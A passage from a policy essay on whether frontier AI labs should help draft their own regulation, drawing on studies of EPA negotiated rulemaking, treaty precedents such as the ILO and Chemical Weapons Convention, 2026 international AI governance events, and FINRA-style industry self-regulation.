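A 1994 rule on cleaner petrol met opposition even though the EPA had negotiated it with the car, oil and renewable-fuel industries and with environmental groups. One report called the agreement nearly litigation-proof, but within ten days of the final rule's publication, Texaco and the main oil trade association had sued to keep refiners' data confidential. An association of tank-truck companies, which had no representative in the talks, sued because the rule made its members liable for fuel that failed the standard. Drivers complained of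 headaches and higher prices. Venezuela and Brazil then persuaded the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners.

According to Freeman and Langbein, Harter answered that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the negotiators had agreed to, which would mean the lawsuits came from something the agency changed or added. Coglianese replied that outsiders had also sued over rules that the negotiators themselves found acceptable. Both may be partly right, but neither point helps the case for negotiation much. An agency that must answer to the public can't promise to leave a deal unchanged, and people who didn't take part in the negotiations can still sue.

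Lawsuits are a poor measure of a rule's quality. Coglianese himself warns that a lawsuit doesn't prove the process failed. A lack of lawsuits doesn't prove a rule is good either, because companies have no reason to sue over a rule that requires nothing of them.

### What the participants thought

For *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), Kerwin and Langbein telephoned just over 100 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations. Participants gave an average overall rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 78% said that the benefits of taking part outweighed the costs.

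In a second phase, the researchers interviewed people who had taken part in six ordinary EPA rulemakings, chosen to resemble the negotiated ones in complexity, subject and depth of disagreement. Each person answered the same questions about one rule and was not asked to compare the two procedures. The researchers then compared the answers. Freeman and Langbein report that participants in negotiated rulemakings had learned more, rated the rule more highly and were more satisfied than participants in ordinary ones. They call this a "legitimacy benefit" and recommend that agencies negotiate rules more often.

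Legitimacy here means that the people who helped develop a rule find it acceptable. That is much narrower than the idea that the people governed by a rule should have a say in it. A survey of those who helped develop the rule would have left out the tank-truck companies and the drivers with headaches.

The sample was probably also biased in favor of negotiation. Coglianese points out that seven of the eight negotiations succeeded and that only six of the 101 people interviewed came from the one that failed. Kerwin and Langbein left out the farmworker talks because they had trouble finding the participants. Ordinary rulemaking was also popular with those who took part. In an early draft of the second phase, 85% of participants in negotiations and 76% of participants in ordinary rulemaking said that the benefits at least equalled the costs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

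Some of the satisfaction came from getting a favourable rule. People rated the process 0.3 points higher for each extra point they gave the rule for benefiting their own organisation. Freeman and Langbein stress that the negotiators remained more satisfied even after the researchers allowed for this, so the process itself may have mattered.

Weaker groups reported less influence on the proposed rule, with 41% of environmental representatives and 33% of small businesses saying they had little or none, compared with 8% of other businesses. Environmental groups also reported putting half of their available resources into a negotiation, about twice the average for all participants. Freeman and Langbein note that similar gaps appeared in ordinary rulemaking, and they saw no reason to think that negotiation made them worse. Langbein's later paper, *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*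 (2002), however, found that the EPA seemed more responsive when it negotiated but that the outcomes might also be more unequal.

The survey also provides evidence about whether companies share what they know. Participants learned a great deal, and they named one another as the source almost four times as often as they named the EPA. But when information was missing, the most common explanation was that someone had withheld it. No environmental representative reported having all the information they needed, while 70% of the responses from business did. Participants seem to share a lot of knowledge in face-to-face talks but still withhold inconvenient information.

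### Whether agencies follow business comments

Negotiated rules are rare, and companies much more often take part by sending written comments on a draft. "A Bias Towards Business?" (2006), by the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. It compared what the commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the draft and the final version. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction that business commenters asked for, but showed no similar tendency towards other commenters.

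The sample averages roughly fifty comments per rule, so the public hardly noticed most of these rules. An agency may behave differently when newspapers cover a rule, as they would one on frontier AI. The result also doesn't show that the changes were bad, since a company that has to follow a rule may be the first to spot a mistake in it.

"Hall of Mirrors" (2021), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues, used federal rulemakings from 2003 to 2016 to examine what happened after a company's charitable foundation gave money to a non-profit. The non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than those of other non-profits did. When the foundation's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments.

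This partly supports the suspicion that agencies move towards business, and it makes the risk of a captured third party look less hypothetical. The pattern doesn't prove that the grants changed anyone's mind, because companies may choose to fund charities that were going to agree with them anyway.

### Why influence is hard to identify

If a lab asks for fifteen days instead of three to report incidents and the final rule allows fifteen, a researcher who compares the texts would record a win for the lab. But the longer deadline could have come about in several ways.

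The lab may have persuaded the agency, perhaps with records of how long its own investigations take. Or the agency may have learned the same facts elsewhere. If hospitals and banks told it that early incident reports are usually wrong, it would have changed the deadline even if the lab had said nothing. The rule can also match the lab's request because one side anticipated the other. An agency that expects complaints may propose three days so that it has something to concede, and a lab may ask for fifteen because it has heard that the agency plans to choose fifteen.

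Comparing the draft rule with the final one can also miss influence that came before the draft. If the lab makes its case over dinner a year earlier, the first draft may already include the fifteen days it wanted. The lab then sends a comment in support, and the researcher records no influence because the rule doesn't change. In Yackee and Yackee's data, a company that got what it wanted this way would look the same as one that never tried to influence the rule.

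To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need early drafts, records of meetings and the dates on which officials learned particular facts. A record of failed requests would also help, because if labs asked for forty changes and got four, a list of only those four would overstate how often they succeeded.

Comparing AI companies' submissions with final rules raises the same problems and some new ones. There are still few binding rules on frontier AI, so researchers can't average over dozens of them. A handful of labs send most of the technically detailed comments, so it is hard to find similar rules they didn't comment on. Public submissions may also be a poor guide to what companies want. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

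### What AI policy experts report

Because so much lobbying is private, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who observe it closely. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and experts from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked at a company developing general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

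| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Holding back facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to executives' prestige or technical standing | 7 |
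| Media capture | Sponsored coverage, joint events and close ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slowing the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Interviewees named other channels, including the movement of staff between government and industry, less often than the top six. The counts measure how many interviews raised a channel as important, not how much it changed policy, so a channel that works well because nobody notices it would have a low count.

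Agenda-setting was the channel of influence that came up most, and it needs no formal role in drafting. Experts worried, for example, that labs' voluntary safety policies would become the starting point for legislation. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to have their fights "in the technical weeds" because they have better data there than anyone else. A researcher recalled talking with a group at an AI ethics conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. When she asked how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, a large share had.

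Most interviewees feared that industry would make AI rules too weak or prevent them entirely. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that free-market critics of AI regulation emphasise. One of the three thought this wasn't yet a goal, because AI developers hadn't managed to commercialise their products, but that is no longer true of the largest labs. Wei and colleagues didn't interview start-ups or other developers, so they probably heard less about this danger than they might have.

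Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Deciding what would count as capture was difficult because they gave 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but an expert who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about fairness could disagree about whether industry had made the same rule worse.

Wei and colleagues offer their remedies as preliminary. They put most weight on building technical expertise in government and civil society, for instance by fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. They also want:

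- money for universities, think tanks and auditors that doesn't come from industry;
- stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government;
- reporting and monitoring duties that let regulators verify what companies tell them;
- access for other groups at the earliest stage, before anyone has drafted a law.

Most of the experts doubted that transparency rules would be enough, and many saw no good targeted remedy for officials' tendency to adopt an industry's outlook. Wei and colleagues describe industry participation as essential. They admit that wider consultation could slow policy down while AI develops quickly.

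At the time of the interviews, no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could describe how companies tried to influence proposals but not how companies behave once a regulator can fine them.

### Whether the public trusts AI companies

Legislators might also care whether the public would accept rules that labs helped to write. In 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and a similar share had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. People who distrust both may not be reassured by a rule that the two wrote together, but they may also doubt one that officials wrote alone. These answers are only a rough guide because Pew did not ask who should draft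 the rules.

### The missing measure is safety

Studies of negotiated rulemaking suggest that letting affected parties help draft rules saves little time and doesn't reliably prevent lawsuits, although participants are more satisfied. Agencies do seem to shift the content of rules towards what businesses ask for in written comments, for reasons that may be good or bad. Only the interviews concern AI, and they recorded opinions about influence, not its effects.

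None of these researchers measured whether anyone was safer. Kerwin and Langbein didn't try to judge whether negotiated rules were objectively better, and Coglianese counted the days rulemaking took and the court filings that followed, but didn't measure pollution. Speed, lawsuits and satisfaction can't show whether a rule improves safety. A rule that left out most incidents could be quick to write, draw no lawsuits from participants and get a high score from all of them.

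## Treaties and international bodies that let the regulated in or kept them out

Some international rules are old enough to show what happened to the danger they addressed, which the studies of American rulemaking didn't measure. They also vary more than the American ones in how much say the regulated industry had. Four of them cover most of that range.

| Case | What the industry could do | Why governments let it in or kept it out | What the rule became | How it has worked |
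|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (1919) | Cast a quarter of the votes at the annual conference | Governments feared revolution and wanted employers and workers to bargain | More than 190 conventions, which bind only the states that ratify them | Every member has ratified the convention on the worst forms of child labour, but few have ratified some others |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Advise negotiators and host trial inspections, without a vote | Negotiators didn't know how to inspect a working factory | A ban on the weapons, with declarations and inspections for civilian plants | Governments had destroyed all declared stockpiles by July 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
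| World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco convention (2003) | Testify at a public hearing and lobby governments | Internal documents showed that companies had tried to undermine the WHO | Duties on advertising, warnings and disclosure, and a duty to protect policy from the industry | Smoking has fallen, but the treaty's contribution is uncertain |
| Code of conduct for private security companies (2010) | Sign the code and fill a third of the seats on the board that oversees it | Governments hired the companies and had no treaty to control them | A voluntary code with certification and monitoring | Some large customers insist on membership, but other companies can stay out |

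### Employers have votes but no veto

The victors of the First World War founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) less than two years after the Russian Revolution. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual conference. Samuel Gompers, the American union leader who chaired the commission that designed the organisation, wanted governments to have only one delegate each. Others on the commission replied that governments should hold half the votes because they would have to carry out whatever the conference decided.

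Delegates vote individually, and a convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every employer votes against a text and everyone else votes for it, it passes with 75%. To block it, the employers also need about a sixth of the government votes. The same is true for workers, so each side has to persuade governments that its position is reasonable.

A convention of the International Labour Organization binds only the states that ratify it, so employers who lose the vote can still oppose ratification at home. In 1996 the employers' group refused to support a convention on people who work from home. The conference adopted it anyway, but little more than a dozen states have ratified it. In 1999 employers joined a unanimous vote for the convention on the worst forms of child labour, and by 2020 every member state had ratified it. Hardly any government wants to defend child labour, so employers'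 support may explain only part of the difference.

Employers have also used their seats to dispute what old conventions mean. For decades, the ILO's legal experts read a 1948 convention on freedom of association as protecting a right to strike, though the text doesn't mention strikes. The employers' group objected so strongly in 2012 that the committee that examines violations heard no individual cases that year. The ILO's governing body referred the question to the International Court of Justice in 2023. A lab that had voted on an incident-reporting rule might likewise spend years arguing about what counts as an incident.

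### Chemical companies showed inspectors round

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons whose ingredients often have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Negotiators couldn't close every factory that used such chemicals, and they didn't know how an inspector could rule out weapons production without learning a company's trade secrets.

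Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators, and in 1989 Australia brought governments and the industry together at a conference in Canberra. Companies also opened working plants for trial inspections. Officials acted as inspectors and tried to work out what a plant made, while its managers watched for secrets that might leak. Both sides could then see which records and samples were worth asking for.

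The detail in the final rules shows the benefit of this practice. A government must declare any plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year. If a plant exceeds ten tonnes, international inspectors can visit with 48 hours' notice and stay up to four days. If another state suspects a violation, it can demand a "challenge inspection" at almost any site, but the host may cover sensitive equipment or limit what the inspectors' instruments record. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

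Chemical companies had their own reasons to help with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq had made chemical weapons in the 1980s with supplies from Western firms, which embarrassed the industry. Firms also preferred one international system to a patchwork of export controls. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main American trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports, because the convention restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. The Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26.

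The convention also cost the industry little. Hardly any companies earned money from chemical weapons, so the ban fell mainly on armies, while companies faced paperwork and visits. A strict AI treaty, by contrast, would restrict the product that frontier labs sell. When states tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, American drug companies, which had more secrets to lose, opposed routine visits to their sites. The US government rejected the draft in 2001, though it also had objections of its own.

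Governments destroyed their own stockpiles, so the destruction is little evidence of whether industry's advice was good. The inspections of civilian plants are better evidence, since companies accepted them and they have continued for decades. But inspections can't catch everything. Chlorine isn't on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals because it is so common in industry, and Syria's government dropped it on its opponents in bombs.

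### Why tobacco companies lost their place

Tobacco companies had also offered governments their expertise for decades. In the 1990s, American lawsuits forced them to release millions of internal documents. A committee of experts read many of them for the WHO and reported in 2000 that the companies had worked for years to undermine its tobacco programme. They had secretly paid supposedly independent experts and tried to turn other UN agencies against it.

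Tobacco companies still testified at two days of public hearings that the WHO held in October 2000, just before negotiations on its Framework Convention on Tobacco Control began. They could also work through friendly governments. Japan's finance ministry owned most of Japan Tobacco, and Japanese negotiators pushed for weaker wording.

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires its parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines that describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. The guidelines advise officials to meet companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, and in public where possible. The guidelines apply equally to state-owned companies.

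Governments can keep companies out of rule-making and still use their knowledge. Article 10 of the WHO's tobacco convention requires governments to make manufacturers disclose what their products contain and emit. A later protocol on smuggling requires governments to track cigarette packs from the factory onwards and forbids them to hand this duty to the industry, which had been promoting its own tracking system. A government could likewise order AI labs to hand over incident logs and test results without inviting them to write the rules.

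The effects on health are harder to judge. The WHO estimates that about one adult in three used tobacco in 2000 and one in five in 2024. Gravely and colleagues (2017), in The Lancet Public Health, compared 126 countries and found that smoking fell faster where governments had fully adopted more of the convention's main measures. But Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in the BMJ, found that global cigarette consumption didn't start falling any faster after states adopted the convention. Both findings could be right if the measures work but many governments were slow to adopt them, or would have adopted them without a treaty.

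Keeping the tobacco industry out of the drafting didn't stop it from challenging the resulting rules. Philip Morris brought an international claim against Uruguay in 2010 over its rules on cigarette packets, and Uruguay won six years later. Some researchers argue that officials who avoid the industry may be slow to learn about less harmful products, such as e-cigarettes. Independent scientists can study those products, though perhaps later than the companies that developed them.

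### Security companies that help govern their own code

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqis in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Iraqi courts couldn't try them because an order issued during the American occupation gave foreign contractors immunity. The American and British governments relied on such companies and didn't want a new treaty. Switzerland first led talks on what existing law requires of states, then helped companies, governments and campaign groups negotiate a code of conduct for the companies themselves.

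Far more companies signed the code than agreed to be monitored under it, at least at first. Fifty-eight signed in November 2010, and more than 700 had signed by September 2013. That month, supporters of the code founded an association to monitor compliance and hear complaints. Only 135 companies, fewer than a fifth of the signatories, joined it at the start.

The association's board has four directors from companies, four from governments and four from civil society. A decision needs votes from every group, so the company directors can block one if they vote together, and so can the civil society directors. The association can suspend or expel a company, which matters when a large customer requires membership. The US State Department has made membership a condition of some contracts, and Swiss law requires security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the code.

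The Russian group Wagner, whose fighters UN experts have accused of atrocities in the Central African Republic, never joined. No one has shown convincingly that the code makes guards from member companies behave better. Companies that join may already have been more careful than others, as may the armed groups that sign Geneva Call's deeds.

### What separates the cases

Cigarettes kill people who use them as the manufacturer intends, whereas a chemical plant can make ink safely for decades. A government that wants safety can work with a company that is able to sell a safe product, but it has less to discuss with one that can reduce harm only by selling less.

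A lab can make a coding model safer and still sell it, so it has reason to help design sensible tests. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote a draft treaty that would cap training runs, thinks nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. If that is right, asking labs whether to build superintelligence would be like asking tobacco companies whether people should smoke. Governments could exclude a lab from that decision and still ask it to advise on incident reports.

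The cases also differ in whether outsiders could check what companies told them. A chemical inspector can take a sample, and a laboratory in another country can repeat the analysis. Tobacco companies hid their research on addiction and cancer for years. An AI inspector can measure how much computing power a data centre uses, but will find it harder to establish how a model will behave after release. Governments should therefore be able to rely more on labs' advice about computing limits than on their assurances that a model is harmless, though even computing limits can cost a lab money.

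Other groups with a seat also limited what an industry could gain. Employers at the ILO face unions that know the workplace as well as they do. In the chemical talks, rivalry between states helped limit industry's gains, since the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other's factories open to inspection. Rivalry between the United States and China might similarly limit what AI labs could gain, but a group of friendly governments would lack that check unless it gave independent experts real access.

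Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The tobacco and chemical industries differ in nearly all these respects, and governments had much more reason to distrust the tobacco industry.

### The claim that labs are like states

Of the four arrangements, only the voluntary code for security companies gives companies equal standing with governments. The strongest claim for labs' participation is that they should have something close to that standing in AI governance as a whole. It goes back to "The AI Power Paradox", a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection AI.

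Bremmer and Suleyman note that a handful of companies control the most capable models and the computing power behind them. They argue that setting many of the rules of digital life gives these companies a kind of sovereignty, and that governments negotiating only with each other would lack the knowledge and control to make an agreement work. They conclude that companies need a place beside states in the institutions that govern AI.

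The argument is not enough to support its conclusion. Governments may have to negotiate with whoever controls a technology, as they do with rebels who hold a city, but control doesn't give anyone a right to make law. Suleyman also ran a company that stood to gain a seat, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

The claim of sovereignty is also doubtful. Daugirdas argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private actors take part in world affairs only when states let them, and that states can change their minds. She cites an estimate that 56% of international organisations gave private actors some access in 1990, and more than 90% did two decades later. But states have also pushed back. By 2012 the Gates Foundation gave the WHO more money than any government except that of the United States, nearly all of it for projects the foundation had chosen. Developing countries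 then led a successful effort to write rules on how the WHO deals with foundations, companies and campaign groups.

Two events in 2026 support Daugirdas. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company limited how the military could use its models. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic doesn't get to "make the rules". Then in June, the Trump administration forced the company to shut down foreign access to its newest models on national-security grounds, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Anthropic is not sovereign in any ordinary sense if one government can cut it off from its foreign customers.

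Bremmer and Suleyman could reply that the United States has this power because the company is American. Kenya can't order Anthropic to do anything outside Kenya, so to Kenya the lab may look more powerful than most states. But giving the lab a seat would hardly help Kenya, which would then have to negotiate with an American company as well as the American government.

### What the lab heads proposed at Evian

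On 17 June 2026, days after the order against Anthropic, G7 leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Evian, France. The meeting was closed, so most of what is known comes from unnamed sources and an OpenAI briefing, which PYMNTS summarises.

Amodei wanted countries to cooperate, without China, on access to frontier models, trade in chips and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Hassabis called for an American-led standards body that worked closely with other democracies. Altman wanted a broader international forum that would set testing standards, publish impartial analysis of risks and give nations a place to cooperate. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards.

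The executives didn't publicly ask for votes. Brookings quotes Altman telling the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." But a standards body could give labs much of the influence of a vote, because its committees would need people who know how to test a frontier model, and most of those people work for labs.

A body made up of democracies would probably give labs more room than one that included China. Daugirdas cites a study which found that the best predictor of an international organisation's openness to private actors was how democratic its members were. But a body without China would also cover less of the danger. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that people across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use Chinese open-weight models, which a Western agreement wouldn't reach. It gives the example of the UN's work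 on cybersecurity, where governments took about a decade to agree on 11 voluntary norms and did so only with the main adversaries present.

Brookings recommended that the G7 accept the executives' offer with two changes. Governments and civil society would have to help set the standards, under government oversight, and compliance would have to be mandatory. It also wanted the standards to cover how companies treat competitors and users, because purely technical standards would resolve conflicts between national rules for the companies without addressing the public's problems. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, but its advice would give both companies less than they might like.

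Brookings cites two precedents, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee. The task force sets standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk a blacklist that makes banks wary of them. The Basel Committee sets rules on how much capital banks must hold, which national regulators enforce. Neither precedent supports giving labs a seat. The task force's members are governments and two regional organisations, and the Basel Committee's are central banks and bank supervisors. Banks send comments on drafts. The precedents suggest that a standards body can consult an industry, exclude it from the decision and still produce rules that countries follow.

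### The Security Council and the Call for Control

In September, Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council. According to The Indian Express, Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and Altman warned that people could lose control of their future. The Council's rules let it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, but only its 15 member states vote, so neither man had formal power over the outcome.

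Speaking in the same chamber, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. The heads of two leading American labs had asked for more international cooperation, and their government refused the strongest form of it. This complicates the usual suspicion that governments resist regulation because labs have lobbied them. But a chief executive may find it easy to support a global body that his government is sure to block, so the speeches and the refusal don't show what the labs would accept if the body had a real chance of being created.

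Other governments were more willing. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it at first, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. India, Japan and South Korea did not endorse it either, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call.

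Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes much of the text. It asks three things:

- Companies should develop open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" by people who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
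- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross set capability thresholds.

The call has no legal force, and it leaves the thresholds to later negotiations. Its request to companies is also slightly odd, since only a government can make testing mandatory. But it divides the roles fairly clearly. States would set the standards, outsiders would check the models, and companies would give them access. This arrangement is closer to the chemical convention than to the ILO.

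The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call and separately encouraged experts from frontier labs to engage with the UN's scientific panel on AI. This would let labs inform the panel's work while states kept control of decisions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a similar division in AI forums up to mid-2025, where states still decided the agenda and the outcome even when companies and campaign groups took part.

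Without the United States and China, the signatories have no direct authority over most frontier labs, but those labs have customers in the signatories' countries. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers, including India, Japan and Brazil, to open their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and testing before release. The plan depends on the countries all keeping to these conditions when a lab threatens to withhold its best model from one of them.

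### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

At a summit in September, the United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier labs, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a way to alert each other to AI incidents. The Tribune compares this to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, except that both sides in 1963 knew what counted as a nuclear incident. Nobody has said publicly which AI incidents would justify an alert.

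Before Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The main result he announced afterwards was narrower, an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

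Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, that Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he opposed any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent added that American labs had to stay at the frontier because they were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. American labs hardly need their own seat in these talks while their government treats their lead as a national interest. People whom an accident might hurt have no comparable advocate there, especially if they live in neither country.

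### Who will have a seat in Geneva

The next major chance to settle who takes part is the AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans and expects to spend nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, wants the process to include more than governments. But "multi-stakeholder" can cover companies, unions and patients' groups, and the term leaves open which of them would vote, or on what.

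Early preparations for the summit have leaned towards industry and cooperation on technology. India and Switzerland held an official preparatory discussion in Bengaluru at the start of December. IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026) lists officials, scientists, industry leaders, investors and start-up founders among the participants, but no unions or campaign groups. The main topics were shared computing power, data and research, to which industry can obviously contribute. A session on incident reporting or limits on training would need a different mix of participants.

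For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at Geneva's Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts, who ranked companies below every other kind of actor on qualities such as transparency and accountability. The experts trusted researchers and civil society most but thought these groups had too little power. Ebner and colleagues still want companies involved, preferably by sending the engineers who build models instead of policy staff. Engineers would probably be more useful in a discussion of how to test a model, although they also work for the company.

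Some Swiss politicians want the summit to produce independent testing as well as discussion. In inside-it.ch's *Parldigi direkt*, the Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey complains that manufacturers still largely test their own models. He wants Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute to do for AI what the country's Spiez Laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards. Spiez analyses samples for the inspectors of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they don't have to rely on a company's own account of what its plant makes.

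## Self-regulatory bodies, from finance and nuclear power to frontier AI

Three American labs have been planning their own standards body. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' body that Google's proposal also drew on. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that its industry funds it and it regulates its own members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA closely, but the labs' plan reportedly includes no such supervision.

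### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public has to join FINRA, and its brokers have to register with it. In 1938 Congress let brokers form associations under the SEC's supervision but left membership voluntary. Staying out was expensive because members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other. Congress didn't make membership compulsory until 1983. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

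Members fund FINRA through fees, so it can pay market salaries without asking Congress for money. Its budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's, as Thomas notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). FINRA also collects the fines it imposes, which critics regard as a conflict of interest.

The SEC currently requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Brokerage firms elect seven of the others. Small firms choose three, large firms three and mid-sized firms one, so the biggest banks can't fill all the industry's seats.

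Suppose FINRA wants brokers to report customer complaints within 10 days instead of 30. Its staff draft a rule, usually ask for comments, and take the text to the board. If the board agrees, FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments again. The SEC then has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review. It can extend that deadline, but even a longer review must end within about eight months. A minor change, such as a new form for the reports, takes effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend it. Besides approving or rejecting FINRA's proposals, the SEC can amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

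FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate complaints. If they charge a broker who won't settle, a panel hears the case, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the broker, order repayment to customers, or bar the broker from the business for life. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. American constitutional law allows a private body to use government power only under the government's supervision. A private AI body using legal power to ban a lab's model would face the same limit.

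### What FINRA has caught and missed

Law professor Andrew Tuch examined FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 in "The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers" (2014). He found that FINRA seldom disciplined investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and share sales, although its rules covered them. Those years include the financial crisis, so there was probably more to punish. But the bankers' clients are mostly large companies with their own lawyers, so FINRA may have sensibly spent its time on brokers who sell to pensioners.

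Its record with those brokers is mixed too. "The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's public records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA collected and published these records, but still let many of these advisers keep working.

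The worst failure came before FINRA had its present name, when the dealers' own association both ran the Nasdaq market and policed it. In 1994 two economists reported that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many large stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it might have been 12.5 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them could lose an extra $125. The SEC had to step in and required a more diverse board with seats for the public.

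FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although his firm was a member. The SEC missed it too, despite having received detailed tips about him, so public regulators can fail in the same way as private ones.

Investment advisers provide a rough comparison because the SEC regulates them directly, without a self-regulatory body. In 2011 the SEC examined about 8% of the advisers registered with it, while the SEC, FINRA and other self-regulatory bodies together examined more than half of brokers. Industry money evidently paid for many more inspections, though their number is weak evidence of their quality. Thomas adds that the SEC has repeatedly judged that self-regulation's benefits in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC isn't a neutral judge, since it would have to do FINRA's work if FINRA closed.

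### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened the companies that ran reactors. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, though no law requires them to join.

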